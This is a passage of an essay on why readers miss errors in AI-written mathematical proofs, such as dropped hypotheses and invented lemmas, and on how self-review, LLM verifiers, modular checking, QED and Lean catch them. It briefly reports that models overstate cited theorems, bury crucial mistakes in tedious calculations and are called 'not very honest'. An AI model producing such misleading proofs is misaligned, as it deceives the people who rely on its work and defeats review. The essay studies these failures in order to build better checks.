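Readers may have checked some of the 122 assertions in the first row without saying so, since many were easy. The 19 assertions in the third row are more revealing, because these readers were unsure whether a step followed and decided by testing whether it was true. One of them was checking the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. He tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on.

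Another mathematician examined a formula for the sum of all divisors of n. For each divisor d smaller than √n, the formula adds d and its partner n/d. He tried n = 8, which pairs 1 with 8 and 2 with 4. These add up to 15, the correct sum, and he saw from the example why the pairing works.

But the formula holds only when n is not a perfect square. For n = 9 it gives 1 + 9 = 10, while the divisors 1, 3 and 9 add up to 13, because 3 is its own partner and the formula leaves it out. The proof had ruled out squares using its assumption that n leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The mathematician's test number, 8, does not satisfy that assumption, but it is not a square, so the test would have succeeded even if the proof had never ruled out squares.

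Experts do look for a line's justification, but when they can't find it quickly, they sometimes settle for evidence that the line is true. This is a reasonable way to judge a statement, but it doesn't show that the author had a proof.

Skimming is a less likely cause. On average, the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study had used half their reading time before they first looked at a proof's last line. One of them said that she usually scans a proof before reading it closely, but her eye movements showed no such scan. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) also found no evidence of skimming when mathematicians read whole research papers. The reader's purpose may also matter little. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found negligible differences in eye movements between people reading to check a proof and people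 reading to understand it.

### The argument from fluency

Models might also mislead readers by writing well. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Readers take fluent prose and correctly used technical terms as a sign that the author is competent.
2. Among human authors, this sign is fairly reliable.
3. In proofs by language models, it is much less reliable.
4. Therefore, readers who rely on it will trust model-written proofs too much.

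An example with made-up numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that half of all proofs by people are valid, and that 90% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones are fluent. Then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75% of the fluent proofs are valid. Now suppose that half of a model's proofs are valid but all of them are fluent. Only 50% of its fluent proofs are valid, but a reader who is used to human authors would be 75% confident in each one.

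There is good evidence that readers respond to who wrote a proof and how it looks. Six of the eight mathematicians Weber studied said they would check a colleague's proof differently from a student's, and four said they would be more inclined to think a doubtful line was wrong if a student had written it. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, list relying on other mathematicians who have read the proof as one of three ways mathematicians read. Format matters to less experienced readers. Weber cites a study by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments in a traditional two-column layout but rejected valid proofs written in paragraphs.

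None of this evidence isolates the effect of fluent prose. Readers can use the name on a paper to recall the author's past work, but good prose doesn't give them that information. They plausibly rely on the prose when they don't know the author, but testing this properly would require showing them the same flawed proof in polished and clumsy versions.

The best evidence that fluent technical language was a reliable sign of understanding in human authors is testimony from people who read proofs for a living. Howlett (2026) interviewed Mohammed Abouzaid for *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, after the first round of First Proof. Abouzaid said that checking the answers had been difficult, and described the reaction a mistake could provoke: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

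His remark also suggests why the sign used to work. A person usually learns the vocabulary of a research field by working through its theorems and examples, and picks up many of the theorems' conditions along the way. Even then, the sign could mislead. Lamé knew the vocabulary of number theory but assumed unique factorization where it fails.

The earlier cases show that it can fail for models. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled its false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure a fundamental result in "constructive field theory", which is the right name for the field. Howlett reports that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or place a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Overstating a theorem often means dropping one of its hypotheses.

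Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved in First Proof, told Howlett that students make errors without trying to, but "the models are not very honest." The training incentives described in the previous section could produce proofs that look dishonest without any intention to deceive, and the effect on a reader would be the same.

Despite these cases, fluency can still help readers judge a proof, because a weak model may write clumsily about a subject it handles badly. The argument requires only that fluent invalid proofs be more common from models than from people.

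### Can experienced readers adapt?

Readers may, however, learn to catch these errors. Weber's interviews show that mathematicians already adjust their reading to the author. They can do the same for a model, which has its own typical faults. The referees in First Proof's second batch knew they were judging machine-written proofs, and all three referees of the geometry proof noticed the circular "Quoted Theorem".

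Adapting has drawbacks, though. One of Weber's mathematicians said that he usually assumes a strange step in a student's proof is nonsense, because he would never finish grading if he gave every student the benefit of the doubt. If he read a model's proofs the same way, he would reject valid but unusual ones. To avoid that, he would have to work through every strange step with the patience he now reserves for colleagues.

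A reader can be suspicious of a proof and still not know where to look. Three experts passed the Aletheia proof of Question 8 that the system's own team rated inadequate, although the experts knew that a machine had written it. Experienced readers probably miss fewer faults, but part of the difficulty comes from the faults themselves.

### Nothing on the page is wrong

A dropped hypothesis is an omission, so a reader can check every sentence and find each one true. For example, "the sum of the divisors of n is the sum of d + n/d over the divisors d below √n" is true when n is 8. The formula requires that n not be a square, but a reader who has only seen it used for non-squares may not think to ask whether it has conditions.

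The information that settles the question may also be far away in the text, as in the textbook proof of Rolle's theorem. Yet when Inglis and Alcock's participants read the nine-line argument about primes, their eyes moved mostly between neighbouring lines. Only three kinds of longer jump occurred more than once per reader on average. Readers can remember an earlier line without looking back at it, but this is easier when an argument is nine lines long than when it is thirty pages long.

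If the proof names the theorem, looking it up can make a reader more likely to miss a dropped hypothesis. The reader can confirm in any number theory textbook that Euclid's lemma exists, and may be tempted to stop there without checking whether the number in the proof meets the lemma's condition.

### Valid steps after a false one

The argument about primes in Inglis and Alcock's study contains an invented lemma. It claims to prove that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 on division by 4, as 5, 13 and 17 do:

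1. Suppose that there are only finitely many such primes, p₁, …, pₙ.
2. Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4. Then a leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.
3. Every number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is divisible by a prime that also leaves remainder 1. *(Invented lemma)*
4. But none of p₁, …, pₙ divides a, because each divides the product and none divides 4.
5. This is a contradiction.

Line 3 is false. The number 9 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, but its only prime factor is 3. The construction in line 2 produces this counterexample when 5 is the only prime on the list, since a is then 9. If the list is 5 and 13, a is 69 = 3 · 23, and both factors leave remainder 3.

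Everything after line 3 follows correctly. Line 4 contains a small argument that a reader can check, which may make it seem that the whole proof has been checked. Line 3 also resembles a true statement. Every number that leaves remainder *3* on division by 4 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3, since otherwise all its prime factors would leave remainder 1, and so would their product. A reader who half remembers the standard proof for remainder 3 may recognise its outline and read on.

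Eight of the 18 undergraduates accepted the argument. All 12 mathematicians rejected it, but its false claim is elementary and has a one-digit counterexample. The false premise about the Φ⁴₃ measure plays the same role in a proof, but refuting it took research papers.

### When the conclusion is true

There are infinitely many primes of this kind, so a reader who knows the theorem has no reason to distrust the conclusion. One of Weber's mathematicians said that when he reads papers for his own research, he skips the proofs if he is convinced the result is true. That saves time when the purpose is to use the result, but a reader who did this when checking a proof would accept almost any proof of a true statement.

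The same thing can happen to a single lemma. An audit of one of the results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 found a correct lemma whose printed argument used a condition the wrong way round. A simpler, made-up example works like this:

*Lemma.* If 0 ≤ aₙ ≤ 1/n² for every n, then a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is finite.

*Proof.* Since aₙ ≥ 1/n² and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, the sum of the aₙ is finite by comparison.

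The lemma is true, but the proof has the inequality backwards. By the same reasoning, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … would be finite, because 1/n is at least 1/n². A reader who knows the comparison test may see the intended inequality instead of the printed one. Someone who tests the lemma on examples, as Weber's mathematicians sometimes did, will find that it holds every time.

Flipping the inequality sign fixes this error. The error is more serious if a later step relies on the incorrect inequality, and a reader who has accepted the lemma because it is true won't be looking for that dependence.

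### Too much to read

The six arguments in Inglis and Alcock's study are only a few lines long. The mathematicians spent 349 seconds on the formulas, about 45% of their reading time, so they took about 13 minutes in total, or roughly two minutes per argument. If a page holds five arguments of that length, careful reading takes about ten minutes a page, and 1,000 pages take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. Research mathematics is much harder than these exercises, so it would take longer.

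Litt told Howlett that the models in First Proof's first round had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". For the second batch, the organisers limited the human solutions to eight pages each. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert, who helped prepare the problems, describes a plan to bring experts together for two days to grade the machines' answers. Journal refereeing can take months, so a reader with two days has to choose which steps to examine closely.

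Reading the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 is a larger task. At one week each, a single referee would need almost 14 years.

More time doesn't guarantee that a reader finds the fault. One student in Selden and Selden's study spent 15 minutes on an error-filled argument of a few lines, then accepted it apart from a minor notation problem. Weber's mathematicians spent at most 20 minutes on any proof, and he points out that checking a proof in practice can take weeks.

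In a longer proof, readers also have less time for each step. A referee who has ten hours and needs ten minutes to check a step properly can check 60 steps. That covers all of a 60-step proof, but if a 600-step proof has one bad step, a referee who picks steps at random has a one in ten chance of checking it. Experts do much better by going to the steps that look hardest. But An and colleagues found that models often explain easy steps in more detail than hard ones, so a referee who judges difficulty by the amount of detail will spend those ten hours on the wrong steps.

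## Which checks catch them

A referee with ten hours has to choose which steps to examine, but a program can go over every line. Whether the program finds a fault depends on what it has to do at each line. The checks in this section range from adding an instruction to a prompt, which takes almost no effort, to writing a formal proof, which can take experts years.

### Asking the model to check its own work

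Guo and colleagues tested the cheapest check in 2025. Besides the prompt mentioned earlier, which asked three models for rigorous reasoning and a proof of every nontrivial theorem, they tried one that told the model to go back over its answer step by step and one that combined the two:

| Model | No reflection | Step-by-step review | Rigorous reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro | 24.5% | 24% | 28% | 29% |
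| o4-mini | 21% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37% | 36% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

The changes ranged from a 4.5-point loss to a 4.5-point gain. Only the combined prompt raised all three scores, and it raised DeepSeek-R1's by a single problem.

Guo and colleagues also added up each model's best results at each school level, which gave 31.5%, 27% and 42%, and they see these totals as a sign of untapped potential. The totals are 7, 6 and 5 points above the scores without reflection, but picking the best of four noisy results raises a score even if the prompts do nothing. If each outcome were as random as a weighted coin toss, the picking alone would add about 5 or 6 points.

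The prompts targeted logical errors, vague arguments and incomplete proofs. None asked the model to list the conditions of the theorems it used, so the experiment doesn't show whether that instruction would help. The models tested are also old now.

Checking a proof in a fresh conversation removes one obstacle, since the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning. An and colleagues tried this in early versions of QED, their proof-writing system, and found that a model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. They attribute this to reasoning habits that the writer and checker share. But in their later tests, a single model, GPT-5.5, again wrote and checked the proofs, and it did much better with far more detailed instructions for checking. What the checker is asked to do may therefore matter more than whether the same model wrote the proof.

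### What verifiers find

The largest test of verifiers on university-level proofs is the set of 888 model-written proofs that experts marked for Kong and colleagues. Eleven models judged the proofs without seeing the experts' marks. Five of them show the range:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Score for rejecting with the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
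| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 |

The third column is the true negative rate. The last column is stricter because the verifier must also explain what is wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 55.8 was the best result of the eleven models. The explanation matters because without it, an author may change a sound line and leave the faulty one alone.

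The stricter figure is an average mark, not the share of invalid proofs that a verifier rejected for the right reasons. The model that compared the explanations with the experts' comments gave 1 point for finding every error that mattered, 0.75 for finding the first fatal error but missing smaller ones, 0.5 for rejecting the proof on weak or wrong grounds, and 0 for accepting it. A verifier could therefore get half marks for a lucky guess. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs. If each of those rejections earned either 1 or 0.5, its score of 55.8 means that 41% of the invalid proofs earned full marks and 29.6% earned half. If some rejections earned 0.75, it could have found the first fatal error in more than 41% of the invalid proofs.

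Kong and colleagues counted a proof as invalid if the experts marked any error in it, even a recoverable one. A verifier that accepts an otherwise good proof with one wrong sign has missed an error by this standard, although many referees would accept the proof too.

The errors in the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted were:

- 51 unjustified leaps;
- 15 miscalculations;
- 14 incomplete arguments;
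- 11 misread problems and 11 wrong references to earlier steps;
- 10 others, among them one misapplied theorem.

Unjustified leaps are the label closest to invented lemmas, so these figures suggest that verifiers are worst at catching invented lemmas. They don't show that verifiers are good at catching dropped hypotheses. GPT-5.5-xhigh missed only one misapplied theorem, but Kong and colleagues don't report how many the 888 proofs contained, so it may have caught nearly all of them or there may have been very few to catch.

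The same model also rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict. In one example, a verifier rejects a valid stability argument for using a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, including 100 with an unjustified leap.

Strict checkers reject more valid proofs when the mathematics is harder. On 91 proofs of qualifying-exam problems, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted only 53% of the valid ones. Models that were better at solving these problems generally rejected more of the invalid proofs, but they also tended to reject more of the valid ones.

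A verifier's approval is more reliable when more of the proofs it checks are valid. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones. If half the proofs are valid, then 0.789/(0.789 + 0.267), or about 75%, of those it accepts are valid. If only one in five is valid, the share falls to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.8, which accepts most proofs of either kind, the shares are 61% and 28%. An approval from either model is therefore least reliable on problems that the proof-writing model usually gets wrong, where readers most need the check. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs that were hard to judge, so verifiers probably do better on ordinary ones.

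### Running the verifier several times

A verifier may miss an error in one run and find it in another. *Pessimistic verification* therefore accepts a proof only if every one of several runs accepts it.

Kong and colleagues' trained verifier follows this rule with eight runs. On the 94 test proofs, going from one run to eight raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 77% to 85% and lowered the share of valid proofs it accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If about half of the 94 were invalid, the eight-point gain is about four proofs.

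The arithmetic shows how little the eight runs differ from one another. A single run misses 23% of the invalid proofs. If each run missed errors independently of the others, the chance that all eight miss the same one would be

0.23⁸ ≈ 0.000008,

so practically no invalid proof would get through. In fact, 15% did. Independent runs would also have ruined the results for valid proofs, because each run wrongly rejects 18.6% of them. Only 0.814⁸, or about 19%, would have survived all eight runs, but 79.4% did.

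A simple model fits the figures for invalid proofs. Suppose that 15 of every 100 invalid proofs contain an error that the verifier never detects, and that each run independently misses each of the other 85 with probability 9.4%. One run then misses about 15 + 8 = 23 proofs. Two runs together miss 15 + 85 × 0.094², or just under 16, and eight runs miss about 15. In this model, almost all the benefit of repeating the check comes from the second run, and no number of runs catches the remaining 15.

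Real errors don't split neatly into two groups, but the model helps show when repeating a check is worth the money. If a verifier happens to overlook the word "prime" in one run, another run may catch it, but a verifier that applies Euclid's lemma to every number that isn't a square will make the same mistake each time. A second verifier with different weaknesses can help more than a repeat of the first. If two verifiers each miss 23 of 100 invalid proofs, about 5 get past both when their misses are independent, and 23 do when they always miss the same ones.

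Training improved the verifier more than repetition did. Before training, the underlying model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected 51.6% of the invalid test proofs. Rewarding it for correct verdicts raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding correct reasons as well raised it to 72.1%. Adding more hard examples, most of them invalid, raised it to 79.8%, but the share of valid proofs it accepted fell to 56.8%. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair invalid proofs with the experts' suggestions and using the repaired proofs as additional valid examples.

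The 85% figure probably doesn't apply to research problems, because Kong and colleagues give their trained verifier a reference solution for each problem, and nobody has one for an open question. Eight runs also take eight times as much compute as one.

### Checking one condition at a time

A verifier that reads a whole proof at once has many things to check, and the condition that determines whether a step is valid may be pages away from that step. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite the proof as modules, each consisting of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary prose. The model then checks each module in a separate call, taking the results that the module uses as already proved. No module may depend on itself, directly or through other modules, which rules out circular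 arguments.

One of their examples is a proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof establishes early on that a set S can't contain both d and −d for any nonzero number d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two statements are far apart in the full proof but next to each other in the module for the lemma, where the verifier detected that the second is stronger.

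The method works only if the rewriting preserves the mistakes. The model might fill a gap as it rewrites, and the verifier would then approve a proof that differs from the original. In their test on research problems, Barkallah and colleagues therefore told the model to add nothing. If the original asserts a claim without proving it, the module's proof must be either that assertion or the word "None". An invented lemma then becomes a module with a conclusion and no proof, which is much easier to notice than a "clearly" in the middle of a paragraph. The verifier may accept an empty proof only if it can supply the argument from standard knowledge. If the missing argument needs a nontrivial result, the verifier must state that result with all its conditions.

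For every theorem that a module cites, the verifier follows a fixed procedure:

1. Find the theorem in a credible source and quote its hypotheses and its conclusion word for word.
2. Go through the hypotheses "ONE ASSUMPTION AT A TIME" and decide whether each holds in the proof, with a reason.
3. Check that the proof uses the conclusion in the source and not a stronger one.
4. Reject the step if any hypothesis fails or if there is no way to confirm it.

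The verifier must also look for a counterexample to the module's conclusion. This would quickly expose the false claim about "interesting pairs", since adding 6 to the list 0, 1, 4 disproves it.

The proofs that answered Weinberger's question in First Proof with a fixed-point theorem are a good test of the procedure. They argued that a certain symmetry of the universal cover must leave some point where it is. The Lefschetz theorem gives this list:

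| Hypothesis | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The map is continuous | Yes | It is a symmetry of the space |
| The space is reasonably well behaved | Yes | It is a manifold |
| The space is compact | No | The cover goes on forever, like the line that covers a circle |
| The map's Lefschetz number is not 0 | Yes | It is 1, because the space has the same rational homology as a point |

Three of the four hypotheses hold, but the third fails, so the verifier should reject the step.

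The first instruction, to quote the source, is essential because both proofs in the tests stated the theorem without its compactness hypothesis. A verifier or a human reader who took the list of hypotheses from the proof would have had only three rows to fill in and would have written "yes" in each.

### How much it helps

Barkallah and colleagues tested this version on 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch. The referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors, or about 16. The comparison method, in which GPT-5.5 read each proof whole, found 54%, or about 13. About three quarters of each method's objections matched an error the referees had recorded.

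The difference of about three errors is better evidence for cutting proofs into modules than for checking conditions one at a time, because Barkallah and colleagues also told the comparison verifier to check that the proof used every cited result correctly and to look for counterexamples. Measuring the effect of checking conditions one at a time would require running the same verifier with and without that procedure.

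The figures also depend on a language model that decided whether each objection matched a referee's. Barkallah and colleagues reviewed eight objections that their method had raised and this model had counted as correct, and they disagreed with the model about two. The true share of errors found may therefore be lower.

Repeated runs raised the share of errors found by the modular method to 71% but hardly changed the share found by the comparison method. The arithmetic above predicts such a small change when a verifier keeps missing the same errors.

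A larger test used 100 preprints whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. The verifiers ran on a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, saw only the papers, and did not use the step-by-step procedure for cited theorems. After eight runs, both methods still missed about 40% of the known errors, although the modular method found more of them and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. Some of the unmatched objections may have been right, since the authors may not know of every error in their papers.

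On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, the modular method and reading the whole proof both found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. In its last stage, the model compares each objection with the original proof and drops those caused by the method's rewriting of the proof. When Barkallah and colleagues left out this stage, the modular method did worse than reading the whole proof.

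The modular method costs roughly ten times as much as reading the whole proof at once. For eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, it cost about $1.32 per competition solution, compared with $0.15, and $7.72 for a research paper, compared with $0.76. Even $7.72 is far less than the cost of a day of a referee's time, so cost is not a good reason to skip the check for a proof that matters.

### The checks in QED

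An and colleagues built a similar check into QED and also changed what the model writing the proof must include. For each cited theorem, it must give the exact statement, the source and an argument that every condition holds. It must also mark the hardest original steps and write them out in full, without words like "clearly". This shows the verifier where to look and gives it specific claims to check.

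Verification has six phases. The first compares the problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes, because models sometimes prove an easier statement. The third checks that each citation's link works, that the title and authors match, that the source contains the theorem in the same words, and that the theorem's conditions hold. The fourth requires an outline of the proof that lists the conditions of every cited theorem as separate goals. The last is a line-by-line reading, done only if the proof has passed all the other phases.

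QED attempted 18 research projects set by mathematicians and solved five. Using GPT-5.5 to both write and verify proofs, it produced 214 candidates and accepted 17. Experts agreed with all 17 acceptances.

That is the best record of any verifier discussed here, but it covers only 17 proofs. A verifier that was wrong about 16% of the proofs it accepted would still get 17 right in a row about one time in twenty (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). Several of the 17 may also belong to the same project, which would make them weaker evidence than 17 unrelated proofs. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were valid. A very strict verifier could have the same perfect record while rejecting valid proofs, as GPT-5.5-xhigh often did in Kong and colleagues' test. That is acceptable for an author who can keep generating new candidates, but not for somebody who has one proof and wants to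 know whether it is right.

An and colleagues also removed some of the checks on two probability problems. Without the rules for citations, the model misstated a theorem in some attempts and applied it where it didn't hold. Without the independent citation check, one proof based a key step on a theorem that appears only in unpublished notes. Without the marked steps, the model proved the easier half of an estimate and left the harder half as a sketch. The checks were meant to prevent these faults, but two problems are too few to show how often each check makes a difference.

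The five solved projects cost between about $50 and $1,000 each, including the search for the proof.

### How Lean treats a hypothesis

All the checks so far rely on a language model's judgment. A formal proof is checked by a program that applies fixed rules. In Lean, a theorem works like a function that takes proofs of its hypotheses as inputs and returns a proof of its conclusion, so the author has to prove every hypothesis to apply the theorem.

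In Mathlib, Lean's main library, the dominated convergence theorem takes the functions fₙ, their limit f and a dominating function, and requires these proofs:

| Condition | Name of the input in Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Each fₙ is measurable | `F_measurable` |
| fₙ(x) tends to f(x) for almost every x | `h_lim` |
| The dominating function is at least \|fₙ(x)\| for every n and almost every x | `h_bound` |
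| The dominating function has a finite integral | `bound_integrable` |

Suppose an author tries to apply the theorem to the rectangles of height n and width 1/n, with their smallest dominating function g. The author can prove the first three conditions, but the fourth remains an open goal, a statement that still needs a proof. Lean will not accept the result without that proof, and none exists because the integral of g is infinite. In prose, the author could have written "by dominated convergence" and skipped the fourth condition.

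The same goal stays open for the harmless variant, in which the functions equal n only between 1/(n+1) and 1/n, even though the exchange is correct in that case.

Similarly, Mathlib's version of Euclid's lemma for powers requires a proof that the divisor is prime. In the proof about √m + √n, the author knows only that m isn't a square, so they can't supply a proof that m is prime.

An invented lemma can turn up in a Lean proof in four ways:

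- The author cites a theorem that does not exist. Lean reports an unknown name and stops.
- The author states the lemma and writes "sorry" in place of its proof. Lean gives a warning. A command that lists everything a theorem depends on also shows the placeholder.
- The author declares the lemma to be an axiom. Lean gives no warning, but the same command lists the axiom.
- The author adds the lemma to the hypotheses of the main theorem. Lean gives no warning, and the command lists nothing unusual.

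The last is the most dangerous, because the formal proof is correct. For example, Lean would accept a proof of "if the sum of any two positive irrational numbers is irrational, then √2 + √3 is irrational". But the condition is false, so the theorem proves nothing about √2 + √3. Only someone who reads the statement will notice this. To catch the same trick in prose, Barkallah and colleagues added a separate check that rejects a proof if it relies on an assumption missing from the original problem.

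This certainty requires translating the proof into a formal language. Barkallah and colleagues note that formal libraries still lack much of what research mathematics needs, and that formalizing a research result can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance. Models also write far better proofs in prose than in Lean, as the MA-ProofBench results showed. Formalizing a single doubtful lemma often takes much less work than formalizing the proof around it, so an author can begin with the step that a verifier or referee questioned.

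### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. The translation into Lean can then omit the same hypothesis that the written proof dropped.

Some of the differences come from Lean's conventions. Every function in Mathlib has an integral, because the library assigns the value 0 when the true integral is infinite or doesn't exist. The dominating function g from the example above therefore has integral 0 in Lean. This is a problem only if a statement omits the condition that g is integrable, which the dominated convergence theorem includes.

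Suppose a paper claims that a function u has finite energy, meaning that the integral of u² is finite, and somebody writes this in Lean as "there is a number C such that the integral of u² is at most C". The two statements are equivalent on paper, but in Lean the second is true of every function. If the energy is finite, C can be its value. If the energy is infinite, Lean sets the integral to 0 by convention, so C = 0 works. The statement can therefore be proved in two lines without using anything from the paper.

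Subtraction can cause similar trouble. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 because −1 is not a natural number. This means no natural numbers a and b satisfy a − b < 0, so anyone can prove a theorem that assumes it, whatever the conclusion.

A statement can also fail to serve its purpose when Lean is not involved. When QED worked on a problem about wave equations, it found a function and proved that it had all the required properties. The experts then realised that the solution was a degenerate case and that they had made the requirements too weak. They strengthened the requirements, and QED found another function. The first proof had no faulty step for a verifier to find, and a formal version would also have passed.

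A reader therefore has to compare the formal statement with the paper, even for those of OpenAI's manuscripts that come with Lean proofs. This is much less work than checking the proof, because the reader needs to look only at the final theorem and the definitions it uses. Those definitions may be long, though, and any of them can omit a condition or contain one that is easy to miss.

Two tests make the comparison more reliable. The first is to prove that a standard example meets all the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem applies to something. With the condition a − b < 0, no example exists, so trying to find one exposes the mistake. The second is to take an object that a definition should exclude and try to prove that the definition excludes it. The constant function 1 on the whole line has infinite energy, so it should fail the test for finite energy, but it passes under the formal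 version above.

Even if the formal statement matches the written one, the written proof may still contain an invented lemma that the formal proof avoids by using a different argument. A reader who only wants to use the theorem can ignore this, but anyone adapting the written argument to a new case still has to check the conditions in the text.
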